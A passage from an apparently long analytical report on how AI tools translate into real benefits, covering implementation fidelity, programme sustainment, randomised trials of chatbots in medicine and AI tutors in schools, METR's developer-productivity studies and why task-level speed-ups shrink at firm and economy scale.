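- The offer must raise take-up, and it must not put off people who would otherwise have taken part. Both are easy to accept here.
- The offer must affect learning only through take-up. If absent children learned something anyway, perhaps from friends who attended, the division credits their gains to those who came. With 8% take-up, a leak of just 0.01 standard deviations across the whole group adds 0.125 to the estimate.
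- To predict what would happen if everyone took part, the children who came must resemble those who stayed away. The 8% who turned up may have been the keenest.
- The multiplication also assumes that benefits are proportional to delivery. Half a course of reading lessons may well give half the benefit, but half a bridge is no use to anyone.

Angrist and Meager also left out some arms where monitoring showed that targeted instruction had not taken place, including one in Uttarakhand. That is sensible for estimating θ, because an undelivered programme provides no evidence about it. But a forecaster who wants to know what happens when a government buys the programme should count Uttarakhand as a possible outcome.

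Angrist and Meager tested whether better delivery causes better results in a new trial in Botswana, where the government was expanding targeted instruction with Youth Impact, a charity that Angrist co-founded. The standard version grouped children by the hardest operation they could do, such as addition or subtraction. The new version also split each group by how many digits the children could read, so addition pupils who could read three-digit numbers were no longer grouped with those who could read only single digits. The trial randomly assigned 52 classes, with 1,069 pupils, to one of the two versions.

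The finer grouping raised number recognition by an estimated 0.22 standard deviations, adjusted for pupils' starting scores, at a cost of a few cents per pupil. Without the adjustment, the estimate is almost the same (0.21) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.21). The adjustment is a standard way to reduce noise, so the result is reasonable evidence that more precise targeting helps. The new version sorted children by number recognition, so the gain in arithmetic as a whole may be smaller.

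### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

The Botswana trial counts as improving fidelity because it targeted instruction more precisely, but one could equally say it changed the programme, since the standard version did not split the groups. Researchers have argued for decades about whether staff should make such changes.

The case for strict fidelity is that a trial tests one particular set of actions, and once staff alter them, nobody knows whether the trial result still applies. Staff also tend to struggle with the harder parts of a programme, which may be the parts that work. The case for adaptation is that a programme designed in one place rarely fits another, and people work harder at something they helped to shape. Durlak and DuPre found three studies that measured adaptation, and all three linked it to better results. But that is a small number of studies, and the teachers who adapted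 a programme may have been better teachers to begin with.

Whether adaptation is a good idea depends heavily on the intervention. The Carnegie Foundation's *Fidelity of Implementation* describes Dean Fixsen and Karen Blase's distinction between atom-based and interaction-based interventions. An atom-based intervention is self-contained, like a pill, so fidelity means getting people to use it as directed. An interaction-based intervention works through what people do with one another, so its results depend on their skills and coordination. Staff will almost certainly have to adapt it, and the sensible test is whether the changes are consistent with the principles that made it work.

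The Carnegie Foundation places the surgical checklist between the two. The checklist fits on one page, takes about 90 seconds, and is easy to read out. But it prevents harm only if a nurse feels able to interrupt a surgeon, and in many hospitals that means changing the habit of deferring to surgeons.

In use, a chatbot is closer to an interaction-based intervention than to a pill. The company ships the same model to everybody, but the user's messages determine much of what the model produces, and the user then decides what to do with it. The organisers of most interaction-based programmes train the people who deliver them, but hardly any chatbot users receive training.

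An autonomous agent, which carries out a whole job from one instruction, depends on the user's skill mainly when she describes the job and when she checks the result. Where a computer can do the checking, as in the program rewrites at Bun and GitHub, an agent is fairly close to a pill. In most offices it is more like the surgical checklist, because starting it takes a minute but the benefit depends on whether somebody has the time, knowledge and authority to reject its work.

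### Chatbots and medical decisions

The clearest evidence that chatbot results depend on the user comes from a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

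When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did somewhat better than these users at naming conditions and no worse at choosing the right action.

The losses came both from what users told the models and from how they used the replies. Users often left out symptoms that mattered, so the models had less information than in the direct test. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but usually among several suggestions, and many users did not pick it out. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which a second language model played the patient predicted these failures.

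In the trial, the model's benefit over the control group was zero. People already had search engines and common sense, and the model had to improve on those. An implementation factor of about 36% (34.5 divided by 94.9) would therefore wrongly predict a bit over a third of the benefit.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details and giving one clear recommendation. Better medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since the models could already answer correctly in 95% of cases. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to do so.

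### AI tutors in schools

Schools can organise how people use the model, which Bean's trial did not do. Google and its partner Fab AI tried this in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Their *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, half of them assigned at random to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model. Teachers in both groups had the same five to six hours of training. In the Gemini classes, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with the model, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

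Google asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15. After the trial, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Stronger pupils gained more. Google tested its own product, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the exams without knowing which pupils had used it.

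The report also gives an effect of 0.380 for pupils who completed the full 12 hours, which Google DeepMind (2026) presented as 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress. As in the Indian trials, this figure comes from dividing the effect on everybody in the Gemini classes (0.258) by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours (about 69%), which gives about 0.37. The calculation assumes that a pupil who did 11 hours gained nothing. Google's own estimate of 0.016 per hour implies an effect of about 0.19 for 12 hours, half as much. The 0.258 figure doesn't need this assumption and is safer to use.

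The Tennessee trial gave pupils an AI tutor and let them decide when to talk to it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades. Weaker pupils in those grades used the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in their existing remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other practice software.

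Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week and gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. They hardly used the tutor. In the second year 96% tried it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days he practised, and in 17% of the exercises where he made a mistake. The messages were mostly thin:

| What pupils sent Khanmigo | Share of messages |
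|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A question about the maths or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low found that an hour of practice produced about the same gain as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, and they attribute the gains to the practice. Under Angrist and Meager's model, the trial can't settle whether the tutor itself is any good, because pupils used it so little (m was so small) that an excellent tutor and a useless one would have produced nearly the same test scores. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but pupils were no more likely to write to it.

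Attendance records can overstate dose. Google used them to count hours, so a pupil who was in the room counted as having used Gemini. Attendance at the Tennessee sessions was 94%, so the tutor's dose there would have looked nearly perfect by the same measure. Google's message records support its account, since 97.4% of messages were about the lesson, but they do not show how much each member of a pair contributed.

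Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the number to anchor on was 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. That is another treatment-on-the-treated estimate. It assumes that pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions kept none of the benefit, and Oreopoulos and Low call it an upper bound if those pupils did keep some. A district deciding whether to buy the programme for similar pupils should expect an effect nearer 0.06 to 0.08, which may still be worth the price of about $15 per pupil.

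Without a teacher leading every lesson, pupils can spend far less time with an AI tutor than they did in Sierra Leone. The LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor, which pupils were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, or 1 to 2.5 hours over a 30-week school year. If each hour produced the same gain as in Sierra Leone, the total gain would be 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, too small for a school to notice.

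### When use does harm

A small dose shrinks a benefit, but in Angrist and Meager's model it can never turn the benefit into a loss, because m cannot fall below zero. AI tutors, however, can leave pupils knowing less than they would have without them.

In a high-school maths experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low describe, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave guidance like a human tutor's avoided the harm. The pupils with unrestricted access used the model plenty, but probably to get the exercises done instead of learning from them.

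The evidence for restricting AI tutors in schools is mixed. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), some of 334 university students got an AI tutor only after reading the material on their own, while others had it from the start. Those who had it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. The students were paid for good exam results, so they had a reason to learn that pupils doing homework may lack.

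Another approach is to let teachers design how students use AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. The instructors made practice tutors, simulated negotiations and coaches that ask questions, and most required students to attempt a problem before getting help. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when analyzed by class and 0.32 when analyzed by student. Use was still uneven, and one professor said that some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once.

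Li and colleagues credit the gains to local design. They say researchers in the other major studies imposed one protocol on every class, and students did worse. This is an encouraging case for adaptation over strict fidelity, but the trial compared locally designed tools with no such tools. It had no classes using a standard chatbot or a centrally designed tutor, so it can't show that local design caused the gains. The instructors had also volunteered and had technical support from the research team.

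These results vary too much to give one implementation factor for every AI tutor, but a forecaster can start with how a school plans to use the tool. Students have gained about a quarter of a standard deviation twice, in Sierra Leone and in Li's universities, when teachers built lessons around the tool. If pupils can ignore the tutor, it will most likely have about the same effect as the ordinary software around it. If they can use it to avoid doing the work, there is a real chance that they will learn less.

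## Sustainment: whether use and benefit last

Sustainment means that use and benefit continue after the launch period and its support end. The pupils in Sierra Leone made their gains with Google's tutor in eight weeks, while a research team counted their hours. A ministry that bought the tutor would also care whether pupils still used it and benefited in the third year, when the researchers have gone and some of the trained teachers have changed schools.

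Use, fidelity and benefit can last or lapse separately. A clinic may still offer a therapy but skip half the sessions, so use continues without fidelity. Or it may deliver every session as designed but add no benefit, because other care has improved and its patients would now recover anyway. *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) uses "sustainment" for continued use and "sustainability" for continued delivery of the intended benefits once outside support stops. Other researchers use the words loosely, so a program survival rate quoted without its definition could refer to use, fidelity or benefit.

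### How many programmes survive

Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues (2012), in *The sustainability of new programs and innovations*, reviewed 125 studies, mostly of health programmes, and declined to name a typical survival rate. In 65% of the studies, researchers did not define sustainability, and nearly half of the studies used self-reports. Most studies followed up two or more years after launch, but some did so within one year. Programmes commonly kept some parts and dropped others. In studies where observers watched staff at work, fewer than half of the staff still delivered the practice with high skill or fidelity.

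Reviewers also choose their studies by different rules. *Developing a comprehensive definition of sustainability* compares four reviews. One required two measurements other than self-reports, while Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues included any study that tried to find out whether a programme had continued. Long follow-ups remain rare. Of 124 newer studies that Zurynski, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Built to last?*, only 23% had follow-ups longer than five years.

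*Minimal progress toward sustainment* (Dopp, Bongard and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest survival curve. It studied a therapy for young people with drug or alcohol problems, which American treatment organisations had introduced with federal grants. Staff at 66 organisations reported whether their organisation still delivered the therapy and, if not, when it had stopped.

| Time since the grant ended | Organisations observed | Stopped | Estimated share still delivering | Same estimate, study from 2015 |
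|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the grant | 66 | 19 | 71% | 87% |
| Year 1 | 47 | 5 | 64% | 64% |
| Year 2 | 36 | 6 | 53% | 64% |
| Year 3 | 30 | 8 | 39% | 43% |
| Year 4 | 21 | 0 | 39% | 43% |
| Year 5 | 7 | 1 | 33% | none observed |

Each estimate multiplies the previous one by the share of organisations that carried on. At the end of the grant 47 of 66 were still delivering, and 42 of those 47 lasted the first year, which gives 47/66 × 42/47, or 64%. The second year starts with 36 organisations because the interviews with the other six took place before they reached it. This method uses every organisation for as long as it was observed, but the last figure is based on only seven organisations.

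The two curves do not differ significantly, and Dopp and colleagues conclude that a decade of research on sustainment may have had no measurable effect on it. Organisations with fewer trained staff were less likely to take part, so true survival may be lower. A "yes" in an interview also doesn't show how well staff delivered the therapy. If a third of sites survive and fewer than half of their staff keep high fidelity, less than a sixth of the original delivery continues at full quality. This is a rough illustration, because the two fractions come from different programmes.

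School health programmes show a similar pattern of partial survival. Herlitz, MacIntyre and colleagues (2020), in *The sustainability of public health interventions in schools*, found 18 programmes that were followed up after their start-up funding ended. No programme survived whole. One disappeared, and in the other 17 some schools or teachers kept some parts.

*Exploring long-term follow-up of effective implementation trials in schools* (Gardner, Hall and colleagues, 2026) started from 23 programmes that had improved what schools did, but only six had a comparable follow-up. In the four that measured delivery again, schools kept a median of 76% of the original result (range 51% to 122%). The 122% comes from a survey of 15 schools ten years later, all of which still held fruit and vegetable breaks, compared with 82% of a much larger group at the start.

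The two lowest figures, 51% and 61%, come from the only two of these follow-ups that kept a control group. In one, use hardly changed: teachers scheduled 148.5 minutes of physical activity a week when support ended and 146.7 minutes six months later. The effect still fell from 0.76 to 0.46 standard deviations, which means the comparison schools had narrowed the gap. In the other, the share of supported schools with mostly healthy canteen menus rose from 81.5% to 89%, but the effect halved. Neither decline in effect would have been visible without a control group.

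### Why programmes fade

A practice can end when the staff who deliver it leave. In the study by Dopp and colleagues, organisations that kept the therapy averaged 2.5 certified clinicians when the grant ended, compared with 1.0 at those that dropped it. One agency lost its only certified supervisor, and the work "just sort of fell flat after that". Zurynski and colleagues found staffing or turnover among the influences on whether a practice lasted in 40% of their studies, and leadership in 49%.

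Of the 39 organisations that dropped the therapy, 19 did so as the grant ended. Practices can also be lost more slowly, through drift. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues describe how new practices are often added on top of old ones, so staff skip the new ones first when they are busy. The weakened version then produces weaker results, staff conclude that the practice never worked, and they drop it.

Evidence that a programme works does little to keep it in use. Herlitz and colleagues found no visible link between a programme's proven effectiveness and whether it lasted, much as American cities hardly responded to their own trials. Teachers did keep activities that they could see their pupils enjoying. An eight-year study of mental health programmes, cited in *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment*, found that changes of leadership appeared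 to matter and that the quality of the initial implementation did not predict whether programmes lasted. Researchers have rarely tested ways to keep programmes going. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies* found only three randomised trials of ways to sustain chronic disease prevention programmes, two of which favoured the extra support.

Stopping can also be the right decision if the organisation has found something better, so any survival rate that counts replacement as failure will be too pessimistic.

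### Programmes that improve with use

Chambers and colleagues argue that a programme can improve after its trial, whereas most of this research assumes that it is at its best in the trial and can only get worse. They object to "programme drift", the idea that departing from the manual reduces the benefit, and to the idea that the voltage drop is inevitable. A trial covers only a small share of patients and clinics, so developers who freeze the programme afterwards lose what thousands of later users could teach them. Chambers and colleagues compare a good programme to software, which people expect to improve with each release, and to the flu vaccine, which changes with the virus.

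Their alternative is to measure patients' outcomes continuously and keep adjusting the programme to each setting. They present this as a set of claims to test, and the evidence is thin. Among the studies in the 2012 review that tracked recipients' outcomes after launch, ten reported improvement and five reported decline. That fits their view, but programmes that collapse are less likely to have their outcomes measured.

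Few agencies work this way. *An initial typology of approaches used by policy and practice agencies* classified fewer than 10% of the cases it examined as support for a programme that keeps changing. Its example is the Australian physical activity programme above, which the health service refined through a series of trials over seven years. Continuous adjustment needs staff, data and money, which programmes tend to lose when the grant ends. The optimistic view is therefore best read as describing what an organisation can achieve if it keeps funding the adjustments.

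### Abandoned AI pilots

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) is the source of the widely repeated figure that 42% of companies have abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey asked roughly 1,000 people to estimate what percentage of their organisation's trial projects never reached production, so the figure measures failures of adoption rather than sustainment. In the same survey, the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 41% to 60%, and companies that try more ideas will usually drop more of them.

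*‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) gave the 42% as a figure for 2025 "so far", but S&P Global had finished the survey in November 2024, so the figure reflects the models of two years ago.

Newer surveys measure different things, and their figures vary widely. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. *AI Rollback* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. According to PPC Land (2026), 49% of the leaders in a KPMG survey had narrowed, delayed or paused their AI agents because costs exceeded value. The "95%" from an MIT study, which James (2026) repeats in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*, is the share of pilots with no measurable return,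 whether or not anyone stopped them.

Much of the spread comes from whether surveys count firms or projects. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of being abandoned, a firm that runs seven has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of abandoning at least one. Among such firms, over half would have abandoned a project, even though nine in ten projects continued.

These surveys are weak evidence for other reasons too. Managers answer from memory about projects they may not run, and outsiders seldom learn who declined to answer. Consultancies and software vendors sell services to fix failed projects, so they benefit from reporting a high failure rate. Positive findings deserve the same suspicion. For example, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of large organisations are now scaling AI agents, up from 27%. Some abandonment is also healthy. Gartner (2026)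 found that the companies reporting the best returns regularly stop projects that underperform.

### Use after the rollout

Official statistics show no general retreat from AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. In 2025 Gizmodo reported a slight decline among firms with more than 250 employees. By May 2026 about 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to dig.watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The survey's method changed between those two reports, as Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, so they do not show how large the recovery was.

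The share of firms using AI can also rise while some firms stop using it. If the share goes from 18% to 20%, two firms in a hundred may have started and none stopped, or six may have started and four stopped. In the second case, more than a fifth of the original users have stopped. Measuring sustainment would mean following the same firms over time and reporting how many stopped.

Workplace studies give mixed evidence on whether use and benefit last. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave customer-service staff AI-written suggestions. Daily use rose during the trial, though staff used the suggestions in only about 22% of chats. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes an eight-week pilot of Microsoft's Copilot at a state transport department. Employees rated the assistant as less useful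 after trying it than before, but their intention to use it did not change significantly. Eight weeks covers only the launch period, and neither study can show what people do in the second year.

Continued use of one product is a poor measure of continued use of AI. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) followed three yearly offerings of a computing course. By 2026 the leading tool's share of AI users had fallen to 64% on one essay and 59% on the other, while Claude, Gemini and Grammarly together had about a third. Students were still using AI, but a company that logged only the leading tool would have recorded a decline.

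### Accuracy and skill after deployment

A model can become less accurate without changing, because its surroundings change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis warning tool in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the tool was raising false alarms.

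The damage can be hard to notice. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) used one year of American veterans' hospital records to build seven models that predict kidney injury, then applied them to records from the next nine years. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and a doctor who treated everyone above a 20% risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

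The people using AI also change. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved problems with or without an AI assistant and then took a final test. Those who had asked the assistant for direct answers solved fewer problems than in their own pretest and skipped more. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to ask for answers. Because the test came soon afterwards, it is better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill.

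Evidence on whether AI use weakens experienced professionals' skills is observational. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomise doctors, and patients or workloads may also have changed. If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that stopped using the tool would detect fewer growths than it did before adopting it. Continued use may then reflect dependence as much as benefit, and some software developers already refuse to work without AI.

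### When a new model arrives every few months

The therapy in the study by Dopp and colleagues was essentially the same after five years. But AI products change several times a year, and a better version can make up for lost users.

If a third of organisations remain after five years, about 80% stay each year on average (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The total benefit then holds steady if the benefit per remaining user grows by 25% a year (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Recent models may well improve faster than that on some tasks, and better versions can also win back people who had stopped using earlier ones.

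But the 25% has to be a gain in what users get, which a new release does not guarantee. In Epoch's tests on its own work, the leading Claude model improved between October and November, and the leading GPT model did not. Replacing a model helps most where the old model's errors were the main problem, the update reaches everyone through a product they already use, and a computer or a competent person can check the output. It helps little when a manager has lost interest, the budget has run out or pupils ignore their tutor.

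An update can also disrupt the way people already use a model. Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarise claims, and its clerks have learned that the summaries often leave out dates. They check the dates and trust the rest. The next version gets the dates right but occasionally confuses two claimants with the same surname. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but more of them may reach customers until the clerks learn to check for the new error. Instructions written for the old model may also stop working, as may programs that depend on its output format.

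The insurer could stay on the old version for a while, but developers eventually retire old models. A company that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but it will fall behind. Chambers and colleagues' comparison with software fits AI only partly. In their scheme, the people who deliver a programme adjust it using their own patients' results, whereas an AI developer updates a model for millions of customers at once, usually without seeing how the change affected any one insurer's claims. The insurer has to run the same tests on its own work after each update to get the steady improvement that Chambers and colleagues have in mind.

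Evaluations go out of date quickly under these conditions. If a developer releases a model every three months and a trial takes a year to run and publish, the result describes a version about four releases old. In Angrist and Meager's terms, a new model mainly changes θ, what the tool achieves when people use it fully, and has less effect on m, how much of it they use. A 2024 trial is therefore a poor guide to how often today's chatbots name the right illness, but its finding that people leave out symptoms is more likely to hold, unless newer models ask about them. A forecaster can reasonably reuse old evidence on take-up and habits while measuring accuracy again with the current model.

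## From time saved to economic output

A tool that people keep using adds to economic output only if it improves the work or saves time that people then use productively. METR timed programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down, even though models are unusually strong at programming.

### METR's trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, in mature open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When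 they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with 34 economists predicting 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could judge reasonably well which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

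Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output or showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help a lot. The models tested are also now well out of date. People misjudged the effect of a tool they had just used on their own work by about 40 percentage points, so a forecaster should treat reported time savings with suspicion. This finding will probably hold for longer than the measured slowdown.

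METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial and 4% less among the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably measure the effect of AI.

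METR's later trial had trouble recruiting developers who relied on AI. A growing number refused to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The lower pay probably put some people off too, since the earlier trial had paid $150 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

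A trial can badly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the measured saving is zero. Across all ten tasks, she would need 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%.

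The bias in METR's data is probably much smaller than that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. When TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data, the overall estimate rose to 20%. TFD acknowledges that this assumption is a guess about people nobody observed, but it gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be.

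Time also became hard to record, because a developer may set three agents to work at once on different tasks and check on them in turn. If she logs an hour for each task, the trial counts three hours for one hour of her day. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest. That is probably right, but the refusals alone don't prove it, since many developers in the early-2025 trial kept using Cursor after AI had slowed them down.

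### Speed and value

METR has since tried other methods. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value (METR, 2026). The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use a model to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The time saving is large, but the dashboard may be worth little, and she would never have built it without AI.

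The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's timed trial that spring, with different people, found a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

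METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided the dropout problem by giving all participants the same task and an AI model, so nobody would refuse because they had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compared two models, it doesn't show the gain over working without AI.

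Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each accepted change to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours of work by this estimate. The times were estimated rather than measured, and the result describes unusually productive days at a company that makes AI coding tools.

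### A fast task inside a slow job

Even when the speed-up of one task is measured accurately, total output rises by a smaller factor, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose coding is 30% of a programmer's working time and AI makes it twice as fast. Coding now takes 15% of the old working time and the other 70% is unchanged, so the same work takes 85% as long. In the same hours, the programmer can do 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as much work.

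Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share p of the job and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Speed-up of coding (30% of the job) | Time for the whole job | Output in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 85% | 118% |
| 5 times | 76% | 132% |
| 10 times | 73% | 137% |
| Instant | 70% | 143% |

Doubling coding speed saves 15% of the original working time, and going from twice as fast to ten times as fast saves only another 12%. After that, the best way to raise output is to speed up something other than coding.

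New work can also reduce the time saved. If checking the AI's code takes 10% of the original working time, a 15% saving falls to 5%.

The percentage of time saved shrinks again at each larger scale. If these programmers account for a fifth of their company's hours, saving 15% of their time saves the company 3%. If companies like this one employ a tenth of the national workforce, the country saves 0.3%. Spread over three years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a dramatic change in one task can barely affect national statistics. For a larger effect, AI would have to speed up more tasks in more jobs, as agents that test and review code may come to do.

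### More code and little more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, observed this dilution in 718 firms. They used records of code changes, task lists and calendars from January 2021 to March 2026, obtained from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in output at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that output in both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

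Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, which they measured as completed projects and completed tasks whose code had gone live, rose only slightly. The rise was indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Tasks could have become bigger, which would hide a gain, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this.

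The delay was in code review. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. This fits the trouble METR's maintainers had with patches that passed every test. The 30% is an average for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the agents, so individual users may have gained more.

The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, reports in *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (October 2026) that developers using AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software. The percentage increase in released software is therefore about 15% of the increase in code. The institute finds that gains shrink at every step from task to job, from team to organisation and from organisation to economy. Customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, and professionals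 finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster, yet only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. These figures come from separate studies of different people, so the institute has not traced a single gain through every step. Bytes Technology Group, a technology company, commissioned the work.

The gap between how much is produced and how much is used is widest in music. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by software to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to these tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

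That comparison makes AI music look somewhat less popular than it is. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, and any new song competes with decades of older ones. Deezer's count also leaves out songs that musicians made with some help from AI. Still, a forecaster who measured impact by uploads would conclude that AI had taken over half of the music business, and one who counted lines of code would make a similar mistake about software.

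Bottlenecks are most likely to ease at a firm that builds AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week examination of the company. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company's models are improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This is the strongest sign so far of AI raising the output of a whole organisation, but that output is largely benchmark performance.

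### Pay, hours and hiring

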